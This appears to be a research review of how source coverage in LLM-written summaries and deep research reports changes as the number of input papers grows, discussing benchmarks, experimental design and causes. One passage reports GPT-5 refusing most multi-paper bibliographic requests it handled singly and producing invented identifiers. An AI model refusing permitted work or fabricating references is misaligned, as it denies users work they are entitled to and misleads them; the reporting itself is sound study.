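Nine public search and research systems answered 303 questions using web pages. The table covers the five deep research systems as of August 2025.

| System | Sources listed per report | Uncited | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 33.1% |
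| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 5.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 31.2% |

The count can depend heavily on whether it includes listed sources that have no marker in the text. YouChat's reference lists had about 57 sources per report, but only about a third of them were marked in the text.

These figures are rough. The judge model's correlation with human annotators was 0.62 on a sample of 100 support decisions. About 15% of the web addresses were unreadable. Some of the averages are also hard to reconcile. Gemini's reports averaged 23.9 statements with about 0.2 citations each, or roughly five citations per report, which is far too few to cite 85% of 33 sources. The systems chose how many sources to list, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing the number of inputs.

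### Summary of a Haystack

In most tests, someone has to judge afterwards which documents contain a given finding. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, avoided this by creating the documents themselves. Each "haystack" contains about 100 synthetic documents on one topic, totaling about 93,000 tokens. The documents are either conversations or news articles, not research papers.

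To build a haystack, the researchers first had a language model propose about nine subtopics and write several specific facts, called insights, for each. In a haystack about students preparing for an exam, one subtopic is stress and one insight is that a student takes a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. The researchers then assigned insights to documents at random, placing each insight in at least five documents, and had a model write each document around its insights. Because they made these assignments, they know exactly which documents a summary should cite for each insight.

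The model being tested receives the documents and a question about one subtopic. It has to answer in bullet points that cite every document containing each insight. The prompt specifies as many bullet points as there are insights, so longer summaries don't gain an advantage. There are ten haystacks and 92 questions.

The coverage score is the average over all the expected insights, each of which earns 100 points if a bullet reports it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The citation score compares the documents that the bullet cites with those that contain the insight. It combines precision and recall in a single number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The joint score multiplies coverage by citation for each insight and then takes the average. The paper works through this example:

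| Insight | Documents that contain it | Documents the bullet cites | Coverage | Citation F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed study breaks | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 29 | 29 |
| Meditation app | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 73 | 36.5 |
| Breathing exercises | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | No matching bullet | 0 | None | 0 |

For the first insight, one of the two citations is correct, so precision is 50%. The bullet cites one of the five correct documents, so recall is 20%, and F1 is 29%. Average coverage is 50. The citation score averages only the two insights that the summary reports, which gives 51. The joint score is (29 + 36.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 21.8.

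None of these scores is source coverage, but it can be calculated from the example. Twelve documents contain the three insights. The summary cites seven documents, including one in a third bullet that matches no insight, and five of the seven are among the twelve. It cites 42% of the relevant documents and about 7% of the haystack. The joint score is demanding because a summary that reports an insight correctly still loses points if it cites only one of the five documents behind it.

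The 2024 results are dated, but they show why it helps to score content and citations separately. The researchers gave models either the whole haystack or a selection of about 15,000 tokens from it. To make the best possible selection, they used their knowledge of which documents contained the most relevant insights. Each cell gives the coverage, citation and joint scores.

| Summary writer | Whole haystack | Best possible selection |
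|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 / 22.3 / 18.0 | 81.4 / 50.7 / 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 / 16.2 / 11.4 | 76.6 / 54.6 / 43.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 / 51.0 / 37.8 | 67.6 / 64.1 / 44.6 |
| Two human annotators | Not tested | 74.5 / 73.9 / 56.1 |

Given the whole haystack, Claude 3 Opus reported most of the insights but cited the source documents poorly. The human annotators reported slightly fewer insights than two of the models given the same selection, but cited much better. Laban and colleagues estimated the human figure from only ten summaries and warn against reading it as an upper limit. GPT-4o scored the summaries, and its coverage judgments correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.77 between the humans.

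The gap between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of N, because going from the whole haystack to the selection reduced the number of documents and also removed most of the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o's citation score was only 21.9 with a random selection of the same length, which suggests that relevance mattered more than length. That comparison is imperfect, because the scoring still required citations to relevant documents that the random selection had removed.

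*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) later ran the task with smaller sets of about 20 documents per question. When the models received the complete instructions in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a joint score of 31.2, OpenAI's o3 30.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 29.3, GPT-4.1 26.5 and GPT-4o 23.9. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results because the document sets differ, and all five models are well behind the current ones. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) also reused the haystacks, but it scored only the overlap in content with a reference summary, not the citations.

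### Designing a clean scaling test

A test of how source coverage depends on N, the number of input papers, should vary N and hold everything else as constant as possible. Nested input sets are a good starting point. The researcher puts 80 papers on one topic in random order and gives the model the first 10, then the first 20, the first 40 and all 80. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the researcher can also check whether a paper cited in the set of 10 is still cited in the set of 80. Random ordering avoids systematically placing the most important papers in the smallest set, and repeating the test with new random orders shows how much the result depends on which papers come first.

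All 80 papers should be relevant to the question. If the larger sets contain more irrelevant papers, the share of cited papers may fall because the model correctly leaves those out. The studies included in a systematic review are suitable because reviewers have already screened them. The review should preferably be newer than the model's training data, since the model might otherwise repeat the review's own summary of the studies. The model should also receive the same kind of text from every paper, such as the abstract.

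The papers in the prompt need to be reshuffled for each run because their position can affect the score. In *Summary of a Haystack*, GPT-4o's joint score was 24.1 when the relevant documents came last, 13.8 when they came first and 11.4 when they were scattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when they came first. If a researcher always added new papers at the end, the effect of position could not be separated from the effect of the number of papers.

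The experiment needs two arms for output length, one where every summary has the same limit, such as 500 words, and one where the model chooses the length and the researcher records it. With only the fixed-length arm, a researcher could mistake the effect of the word limit for the model's inability to handle more papers. In one test in *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), the researchers kept a 500-word limit while increasing the average number of claims in the prompt from 12.9 to 41.4, which raised the number of source papers behind them from 6.6 to 11.2. A judge model's rating of the summaries' source diversity stayed between 12.1 and 12.4, and the paper concludes that the word limit was the binding constraint.

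Each condition also needs repeated runs, because the same prompt can produce different summaries. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in their 2025 study. In a supplementary test with complete instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction averaged 17.8 points at the default randomness setting and 2.8 at the lowest. Repeated runs on one topic show results only for that topic, so the test also needs many topics.

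The results should include both the number of cited papers and their share of the input set. The figures below are invented. The marginal citation rate is the increase in papers cited divided by the increase in papers supplied, both measured from the row above.

| Papers supplied | Papers cited | Source coverage | Marginal citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.60 |
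| 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.35 |
| 80 | 28 | 35% | 0.15 |

The share falls steeply while the number of cited papers triples, so a report that gave only one of these figures would miss the other trend. With both columns, a reader can also distinguish this pattern from one in which the count stops rising at 22 or falls.

A longer prompt could reduce citations regardless of how many papers it contains. An extra condition can test this by keeping the number of papers at 20 but including four times as much text from each, so that the prompt is about as long as the one with 80 abstracts. If source coverage stays at 75% in this condition but falls to 35% with 80 papers, prompt length alone doesn't explain the decline.

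## How does coverage change as the number of sources grows?

As the number of input papers (N) grows, a summary can cite more papers and still cover a smaller share of them. The number of cited papers (C) can grow in proportion to N, grow more slowly, stay flat, or fall. In the invented figures below, every pattern starts with 5 cited papers out of 10.

| Pattern | Rule | 10 papers | 40 papers | 100 papers |
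|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | C = 0.5N | 5 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| More slowly | C = 2 + 0.3N | 5 (50%) | 14 (35%) | 32 (32%) |
| Flat | C = 5 | 5 (50%) | 5 (12.5%) | 5 (5%) |
| Falling | No single rule | 5 (50%) | 4 (10%) | 2 (2%) |

The second rule has the form C = a + bN, where a is a fixed number of citations and b is the marginal citation rate. Dividing by N gives the source coverage, b + a/N. With a = 2 and b = 0.3, the fixed part adds 20 percentage points at N = 10, 5 points at 40 and 2 points at 100. Coverage therefore drops from 50% to 35% to 32% and approaches 30% as N grows. From N = 10 to N = 100, the number of omitted papers rises from 5 to 68. Each additional paper still adds 0.3 citations, so the drop in coverage in this example doesn't mean the model is getting worse at handling extra papers.

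Coverage falls whenever the share of added papers that are cited is lower than the current coverage. At N = 40, ten more papers would have to add 3.5 citations to keep coverage at 35%, but they add only 3. If the intercept a is zero, coverage stays the same, and if a is negative, it rises. The rule can't hold for very small sets, because it would predict 2.6 citations from only two papers.

An experiment needs at least three set sizes to tell a straight line from a curve that levels off. Both could pass through 5 citations at N = 10 and 14 at N = 40, but at N = 100 the line would reach 32 and the curve could reach only 15.

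### Sets of research papers

A limited search found no experiment that varied the number of research papers or abstracts and counted the in-text citations. The 500-word test in *Reading Between the Citations* comes close, but it rated the diversity of sources instead of counting them. The remaining evidence comes mostly from studies that each kept the number of sources roughly constant.

*OARelatedWork* (Docekal, Fajcik and Smrz, 2024), a dataset for generating related-work sections, has the smallest source sets. Its test sections draw on 6.5 papers on average. A model receives those papers, the paper that needs the section, and a target length. The citation score is the F1 between the papers the model cites and the papers cited in the original section.

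Because the model receives the papers the original section cites, F1 also gives a lower limit for source coverage. If the model cites only supplied papers, precision is 1 and coverage equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1). If it also cites other works, precision is lower, so coverage must be higher to produce the same F1.

| Model | Text supplied from each paper | Citation F1 | Source coverage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
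| PRIMERA | Abstract | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | Abstract | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | Selected sentences | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | Full text | 73% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Abstract | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Selected sentences | 14% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Full text | 9% | 5% |

PRIMERA is a small summarisation model that the researchers trained on this task. Llama scored so low partly because it often failed to write citations in the required format, so its scores don't show how many papers it used. A program that copied the first sentence of each abstract and added a citation scored 99%. It would follow the proportional pattern at any N, but its text would get longer with every paper and not connect the findings.

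GPT-4o mini's score fell by 15 points when it received full texts instead of abstracts, even though the number of papers stayed the same. The full texts averaged about 36,600 words per section. Longer input can therefore coincide with fewer citations. However, the full-text condition also added the body of the paper for which the section was being written, so the two conditions differed in more than the length of the sources.

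N changes more between two conditions in the test by Xie and colleagues. In the first, described earlier, GPT-5.5 received about 25 papers, all cited in the original related-work section. In the second, it received 50 candidates from a search of 1.09 million papers, and on average only four or five of them were among the original citations. The model, prompts, 100 target papers and 2,048-token output limit were the same in both.

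The published averages are enough to estimate how many papers the model cited in each condition. Multiplying recall by 24.7, the average number of papers in the original list, gives the number of matching citations, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of citations. For the plain prompt with 50 candidates, this is 0.175 × 24.7 ÷ 0.104, or about 42.

| Prompt given to GPT-5.5 | Cited out of about 25 | Cited out of 50 | Share cited of the original citations among the 50 |
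|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24 (97%) | 42 (83%) | 96% |
| Stresses grounding in the abstracts | 19 (77%) | 18 (36%) | 60% |
| Organises the text around the target paper | 16 (65%) | 14 (29%) | 50% |

With the plain prompt, adding 25 papers produced 18 more citations, or roughly 0.7 per added paper. With the other two prompts, the count stayed flat or fell slightly. For Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, the count rose from 17 to 21 with the plain prompt and fell from 12 to 11 with the grounding prompt. The pattern can therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model.

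These estimates don't isolate the effect of N, because the larger set was also less relevant. GPT-5.5 may have been right to leave out many of the 50 candidates. The last column partly corrects for this by counting only papers that the human authors had chosen. Under the grounding prompt, the model cited 77% of these papers when it received only them and 60% when they were mixed with other candidates. Under the plain prompt, the share hardly changed.

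In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), the largest set of sources was all 102 articles behind a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Three tools received the full text of every article and the same prompt, which asked for a synthesis under ten themes with a source and page for every claim.

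| Tool and model | Words | Articles cited | Source coverage | Articles cited per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,919 | 27 | 26% | 6.9 |
| NotebookLM, Gemini 3.5 | 3,624 | 41 | 40% | 11.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 7,480 | 79 | 77% | 10.6 |

Coverage varied threefold across tools given the same 102 articles, so the number of sources alone is a poor guide to how many a system will cite. Length accounts for only part of the difference. Claude Code wrote the longest text and cited the most articles, but Codex wrote slightly more than NotebookLM and cited a third fewer articles. Each tool produced only one synthesis, so some of the difference may be run-to-run variation.

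The prompt also gave the tools a reason to omit articles, because it included an instruction to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing. Codex cited 13 of the 18 that discuss it in substance, NotebookLM cited 16, and Claude Code cited all 18.

Across these studies, coverage ranged from 65 to 97% with 25 papers, from 29 to 83% with 50 and from 26 to 77% with 102. The highest coverage fell as the number of papers grew, but the systems, prompts and texts also differed between studies. Coverage also varied more within each size than the highest figure fell between sizes. Readers therefore can't use these figures to predict a new summary's coverage from its number of sources.

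### Surveys that draw on more papers per section

Bao and colleagues varied the number of papers their survey-writing system retrieves for each section. They list settings of 30, 50, 70 and 90 for the papers kept per section after ranking. They compared the resulting references with those in human-written surveys on computer science and medicine. Agreement improved with more papers for methods that favour highly cited work, but the gains slowed beyond 50 papers per section. Methods that ranked papers only by textual similarity improved little at any size. The researchers say their own system kept improving, and they chose 50 for their main experiments.

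One explanation for the slowdown in agreement with human citation lists is that the first 50 papers already include most of the highly cited ones. That has more to do with the search than the writing. Suppose the first 50 papers for a section include 20 that human authors cited, and the next 50 include only 5 more. A system that cites every paper it receives will have 100% source coverage at both sizes, but its matches with the human list will rise only from 20 to 25. A slowdown in agreement therefore doesn't show that the model is citing a smaller share of the papers it receives.

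A larger set of sources is less useful if the extra papers are ones that experts would have left out. In that case, constant source coverage means that the survey cites more marginal work. This shows up in Bao and colleagues' measure but not in source coverage.

Deep research agents make the number of inputs harder to control, because they decide how much to read. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, asked OpenAI's and Google's agents to write surveys of language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages. They observed that Google's agent reviewed many relevant sources but often left many of them out of its report. They gave no counts, so the observation confirms that the gap exists in academic surveys but doesn't show how it changes with the number of sources.

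### News articles

News summaries draw on varying numbers of articles, but researchers often score them on facts instead of citations. In *EventSum*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected 57,984 Chinese news articles on 5,100 events, with 5 to 20 articles per event and an average of 11.4. The number depends on how many articles an online encyclopedia entry and a news search yielded, so an event with 20 articles may also be more complicated than one with 5.

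The dataset's scores measure how many key events, details, causes and time relations from a reference summary appear in the model's summary. They can't be converted into source coverage, because a model could score well by taking all of these from three articles, or score badly after citing all 20.

The reference summaries average 161 Chinese characters, or about 14 characters per input article. They are too short to include a separate finding from each source, and often they don't need to. In an example about heavy rain in Hebei in 2023, one article reports 9 deaths by August 1 and another reports 29 by August 10. The summary gives the later figure and leaves out the article with the earlier one.

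A flat citation count could be appropriate for this kind of news because updates replace earlier reports, but research papers rarely replace one another in this way.

### An audit of 14,000 search conversations

The most detailed estimates of marginal citation rates come from web search. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 7,000 queries from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two AI systems. Each query was answered by two of 11 systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and 13,929 answers remained after cleaning.

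The researchers counted every distinct page in a system's search log as a relevant page the system had visited. They counted a page as cited if it appeared in the log and the answer linked to it. The attribution gap is their term for the number of pages visited but not cited.

| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
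| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Predicted chance of a gap | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Predicted gap, in pages | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

In their summary, Strauss and colleagues say that Sonar visits about ten relevant pages per query and cites three or four. But they report a median of five cited pages, so a typical answer covered between 30% and 50% of its sources.

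The GPT-4o logs are probably incomplete, so the almost perfect coverage figures are probably too high. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs list mainly the pages that the answer cites, which would make N too small and inflate coverage. In support of this, 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that were missing from the log. For other systems, coverage may be too low because their logs may include pages that contributed nothing to the answer.

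The last two rows of the table come from a hurdle model, which splits the prediction into two parts:

expected gap = chance of any gap × average gap when there is one

The first part is a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a gap from the model family, topic and answer length. The second part covers only answers with a gap and adds the number of pages visited as a predictor. It uses a zero-truncated negative binomial distribution, which describes widely varying counts of one or more. The figures in the table are for a current-affairs query with five pages visited and an answer of 2,089 characters. Sonar usually visited about ten pages, which helps explain why its predicted gap is smaller than its median gap of five.

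According to the second part of the model, each additional page visited raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%, while doubling the answer's length lowered it by about 11%.

The number of uncited pages can grow without coverage falling, as it does under the proportional pattern. Going from five pages to six increases the total by 20%, so a 13% increase in uncited pages means slightly better coverage. The same 13% increase means worse coverage when going from ten pages to eleven, because the total grows by only 10%. Coverage starts to fall at about eight pages, but this turning point follows from the researchers' choice to model the number of uncited pages as growing by a constant percentage. They did not test for a turning point.

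Assuming that the gap grows by a fixed percentage with each page also makes the model unsuitable for larger sets. If Sonar's predicted gap of 3.12 pages at N = 5 grew by 13% with every page, it would reach 19.5 pages at N = 20, and at N = 21 it would exceed the number of pages visited. The growth rate may also differ between model families, and the regression allows for this.

To estimate the marginal citation rate, Strauss and colleagues used a second regression on 6,951 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same query, so anything about the query that affects both systems equally cancels out. They ran the regression separately for each of the 11 systems, in this form:

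difference in citations = constant + b × difference in pages visited + c × difference in length + adjustments for topic and opponent

The coefficient b is the number of extra citations associated with one extra page. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, so ten extra pages went with roughly two to four and a half extra citations. Perplexity had both the lowest value, for Sonar Pro at its high search setting, and the highest, for a reasoning version. Differences within providers were almost eight times as large as those between them. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the design of the search and citation process matters more than the provider, although this comparison rests on only 11 coefficients.

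Each coefficient mixes a system's behaviour with that of its opponents, so it is less informative about the system than it appears. Gemini models cited nothing in 92% of their answers, yet one of them had a coefficient of about 0.43, among the highest. When Gemini cites nothing, the difference in citations depends entirely on its opponent, so the coefficient can be high simply because the opponent cites more pages when it visits more. If GPT-4o's logs list only the pages it cites, each extra page in the log should add roughly one citation, but its coefficients are all well below one.

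The regression also fits a single straight line for each system, so it can't show whether the 20th page adds less than the fifth. It compares answers of equal length, so it leaves out any extra citations that come from writing a longer answer when there is more to report. The systems chose how many pages to visit, and some queries may have led a system to both visit more pages and cite more for reasons the regression doesn't capture.

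Design seems likely to affect citation in summaries of research papers too, since Xie and colleagues' prompts changed how a single model cited research abstracts.

These rates may not apply to summaries of research literature. A typical answer in the audit had about 350 words, while the syntheses of the 102 weather articles had more than 3,600. Web pages often repeat one another, so a short answer can omit several without losing a fact. Most of the logs were also far shorter than a literature review's reference list. All 11 systems date from early 2025 or earlier.

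At the audit's range of 0.19 to 0.45 citations per source, 25 extra papers would add 5 to 11 citations. The estimates from Xie and colleagues' test fall outside that range, because GPT-5.5 added about 18 citations with the plain prompt and none with the other two.

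## Why does coverage level off or fall?

If a summary cites about 25 papers whether the model receives 30 or 120, the summary may have run out of room, the extra papers may repeat earlier ones, or the model may have overlooked them. The citation count alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so an experimenter has to change one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would point to it |
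|---|---|---|
| Output budget | Allow a longer summary of the same papers | The summary cites more of them |
| Redundancy | Swap papers that repeat a finding for papers with new findings | The summary cites more papers at the same N |
| Difficulty with many documents | Divide the same amount of text among fewer documents | The model uses more of the relevant text |
| Failure to use retrieved evidence | Remove the irrelevant text around the evidence | The model uses evidence that it had ignored |
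| Losses in a pipeline | Record which papers remain after each step | Papers disappear before the model drafts the text |

More than one cause can affect the same summary. The evidence for each cause comes from different tasks, and often from documents other than research papers.

### The output budget

The length of a summary limits how many sources it can cite:

most sources cited = (words ÷ words per sentence) × share of sentences with citations × new sources per citing sentence

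A 500-word summary with 25-word sentences has 20 sentences. If 16 of them have citations, and each adds an average of 1.5 new sources, the summary can cite 24 papers. This limit has no effect with 24 or fewer inputs. Above 24, the marginal citation rate is zero, and each doubling of the input set halves the highest possible coverage. The summary can cite 80% of 30 papers but only 20% of 120. Citing 80% of 120 papers in the same style would take about 2,000 words.

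The ceiling depends heavily on how many papers the text cites per 1,000 words. This example cites 48, while the three syntheses of weather articles by Al Kalbani and colleagues cited between 7 and 11. At its own rate, Claude Code would have needed about 9,700 words to cite all 102 articles. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 cited about 42 abstracts in at most 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), or at least 28 per 1,000 words.

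A summary can raise its maximum coverage by citing more papers per sentence. If each of the 16 citing sentences adds six new sources, the same 500 words can cite 96 of the 120 papers, or 80%. But a 25-word sentence that introduces six studies has only about four words for each, compared with about 17 when sentences introduce an average of 1.5. Four words aren't enough for a study's sample, method and result, so the sentence can report only what the six studies have in common.

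Allowing more citations per sentence doesn't necessarily improve the content. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that process long inputs with text and images, normally requires one to three citations per sentence. When the researchers set the maximum to one, five or ten instead, the two tested models' correctness scores changed by at most 0.82 percentage points.

The clearest evidence that a budget limits source coverage comes from *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), which gave models 30 papers at a time and allowed them ten citations. The models averaged 9.6 to 10.0 citations, so they covered about a third of the papers. In a pilot that removed only the sentence setting the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, or 73 to 90%. This comparison didn't vary the number of papers, but with 100 papers, a limit of ten citations would cap coverage at 10%, however well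 the model read them.

A word limit is less rigid than a citation limit because a model can write more concisely. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on broad questions and scored each report on how many of the expected relationships between Wikipedia topics it covered. They then reran 24 of the questions with seven models and a target of 1,200 words. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by 47%, from 2,252 words to 1,198, but its score fell by only 12%, from 49.1 to 43.3. Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote 61% more and gained 1.9 points, while Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more and lost 2.4 points. Length therefore affects coverage, but much less than proportionally. The score counts facts, so it doesn't measure whether the shorter reports also cited fewer pages.

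### Repeated findings

A summary can report every finding in its input set and still cite a shrinking share of the papers as the set grows. Suppose a field has 20 distinct findings, and each paper reports one of them at random. A given paper has a 95% chance of not reporting a particular finding, so the expected number of distinct findings in N papers is 20 × (1 − 0.95^N). The table shows the results for a summary that reports every finding in those papers and cites one paper for each.

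| Papers supplied | Distinct findings | Source coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 80% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 17.4 | 44% |
| 80 | 19.7 | 25% |

Source coverage can fall because papers repeat the same findings. If 80 papers share 20 findings, 20 sentences are enough to report them all, so the output budget isn't the cause. A longer summary wouldn't need more citations unless the papers contained more distinct findings. A researcher can detect redundancy by scoring findings and sources separately, as *Summary of a Haystack* does. If redundancy explains the decline, the share of findings in the summary stays high as source coverage falls.

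*Reading Between the Citations* reports the closest test with research papers. The researchers collected the claims that papers on 3D image analysis made about one another and sorted them into types such as criticism, adoption and comparison with a benchmark. They chose ten papers and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write a 500-word report on how other researchers had received each one. They varied the maximum number of claims of each type in the prompt, which also changed the number of papers the claims came from.

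| Maximum claims per type | Claims supplied | Source papers | Source diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 28.1 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| 30 | 36.3 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| No maximum | 41.4 | 11.2 | 12.4 |

The researchers attribute the flat score to the 500-word limit. They also point out that their system selects the most varied claims first, so the claims it adds later resemble those already in the prompt.

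The similarity between claims explains the flat score at least as well as the word limit does. By the calculation above, a 500-word report has room to cite 24 papers, about twice as many as the prompts drew on. Repeating the test with a 1,000-word limit would help separate the two explanations, because the longer reports should score higher only if the word limit is holding the score down.

The flat score is also weak evidence that the number of cited papers stayed flat. The test covered only ten target papers, and an AI judge, GPT-4o, scored each report once. For one target, two settings supplied the same 37 claims from nine papers, yet the reports scored 13 and 10. That difference is ten times the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the table. The published comparison doesn't include the number of papers each report cited, so an increase could have gone unnoticed.

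A deep research agent can also retrieve more documents without finding anything new to cite. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) followed six agents as they answered 830 questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which contained enough to derive the answer. After an agent first retrieved one of these key documents, 58 to 74% of its later search steps added no new evidence.

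If the input set includes everything the agent retrieved and read, search steps that add no new evidence increase N and lower coverage. Only some of these steps are redundant. Of all search steps, 20 to 29% found only evidence the agent already had, while 50 to 70% found no relevant evidence. The repeated evidence came from the same documents, not from separate studies that independently reached the same result.

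### Many documents in one prompt

More documents usually mean a longer prompt, so a drop in performance could come from either. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by varying the number of documents while keeping the prompt length constant. It used 2,417 questions, each with 20 paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles. Two to four of the paragraphs contained the facts needed for the answer, and the rest were on related topics but didn't help answer the question.

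The researchers reduced the set to 15, 10 and 8 documents, and finally to only the two to four necessary ones. Each time, they added more text from the same Wikipedia articles to the remaining documents to keep the prompt the same length. They also kept the necessary facts in similar positions, since position can affect what a model uses. If prompt length were the only difficulty, the scores should have stayed the same.

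In the paper's first version, which tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, most models scored 5 to 10% better with fewer documents, though Qwen2 was an exception. In the latest version, more documents reduced performance by up to 20%, while Qwen2.5's performance stayed about the same. The number of documents can therefore affect performance even when length doesn't change, though not for every model. The models tested are well behind current ones.

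A further test suggests that the difficulty comes more from the documents' similarity than from their number. When the researchers replaced the related paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia, the larger models did better as the number of documents increased. Papers in a literature review are more like the related paragraphs, since they often share terms and methods.

The result is hard to transfer to summarising because the questions had short answers and needed at most four documents, so the model could answer without using the rest. In a review of 40 relevant papers, most of the papers matter. The experiment also used no more than 20 documents and didn't require citations.

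Extra relevant documents may do less harm. Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the documents instead of having it search for them. It answered 87.4% of the questions correctly with only the key documents (an average of 2.9 per question) and 87.5% with all the relevant documents (an average of 6.1). These sets are far smaller than those in a literature review.

*PaperAsk* (2025) gave models the titles of research papers and asked for their bibliographic entries. GPT-5 refused 66% of the requests that covered several papers, although it succeeded when asked for the same papers one at a time. With ten papers per request, 35% of responses contained invented identifiers that pointed to other papers. The researchers say they can't tell whether the number of papers or the underlying search tool caused the failures. The task didn't test whether models could use the papers' contents.

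### Evidence that the model has but doesn't use

A question-answering system can fail because it never finds the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and doesn't use it correctly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, express the chance of a correct answer as a product:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used, given retrieved)

If a system retrieves the evidence for 90% of questions and uses it correctly in 60% of those cases, it answers 54% of questions correctly. Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 60%. In a pilot study, Lu and colleagues put the necessary evidence in every prompt and added varying amounts of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the irrelevant text increased. Because the evidence was always present, the decline had to come from the model using it correctly less often.

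They explain this with a simple model of attention. A prompt has N segments, one of which contains the evidence, and the language model can effectively attend to only T of them. When N is much larger than T, the chance that it attends to the right segment is about T/N. With T = 10, that chance is 10% for 100 segments and 5% for 200.

If every paper is worth citing, the same assumption implies that the citation count stays flat as papers are added. A model with a T/N chance of using each of N papers will use N × T/N = T of them on average. With T = 25, it would use half of 50 papers and a quarter of 100, the same coverage as under a limit of 25 citations. Allowing a longer summary would distinguish the two explanations, because extra space doesn't help a model that has overlooked the papers. The T/N assumption is a simplification, since real models don't choose segments at random.

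Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a component to select the useful passages by their positions in the retrieved documents, and a program then deleted everything else before the main model answered. This raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 19.1% to 33.0% on six sets of short-answer questions. On the four sets that had not supplied training data, the average rose from 20.7% to 33.6%. The gain is consistent with the model missing evidence among irrelevant text. It could also come partly from the trained component, since finding the passage with the answer is a large part of answering the question.

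Stronger agents more often failed to find the evidence than to use it. Liu and Zhu classified an error as a retrieval gap if the agent had found none of the key documents, and as a utilisation gap if it had found at least one. Retrieval gaps accounted for 52 to 64% of errors in five of the six agents, while utilisation gaps accounted for 52% in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. These figures overstate how often agents failed to use evidence, because utilisation gaps include errors where the agent had found only some of the key documents. Such errors made up 43% of the utilisation gaps for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

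The formula needs a different reading for summaries because omissions from a summary can be deliberate, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question is an error. Huang and colleagues used 24 questions to compare what seven models retrieved from Wikipedia with what they wrote in their reports. Of the expected relationships that the retrieved material fully covered, 47% were no longer fully covered in the reports. The models kept 66 to 90% of relationships directly connected to the main topic, but only 16 to 46% of those three links away. This pattern looks more like a preference for central facts than random oversight, and the researchers also suggest that omissions may reflect a model's preferences about what to include.

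The weather study offers a way to tell whether a model can't read a paper or can read it but doesn't cite it. Before the synthesis task, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the same three tools to fill in a table with one row for each of the 102 articles and 17 columns for details such as how the article used the term "Spanish plume". All three completed every row.

| Tool | Rows completed | Quotations given | Quotations with exact wording | Articles cited in the synthesis |
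|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 102 | 101 | 101 | 79 |
| NotebookLM | 102 | 101 | 94 | 41 |
| Codex | 102 | 100 | 100 | 27 |

Codex extracted an exact quotation from 100 of the 102 articles when filling in a table that required an entry for each one. But it cited only 27 in its synthesis, which required answers under ten themes. Inability to read the files therefore doesn't explain the omissions. However, a coding agent can fill in a table by processing one file at a time, so the test doesn't show that the tools could keep track of all 102 articles while writing.

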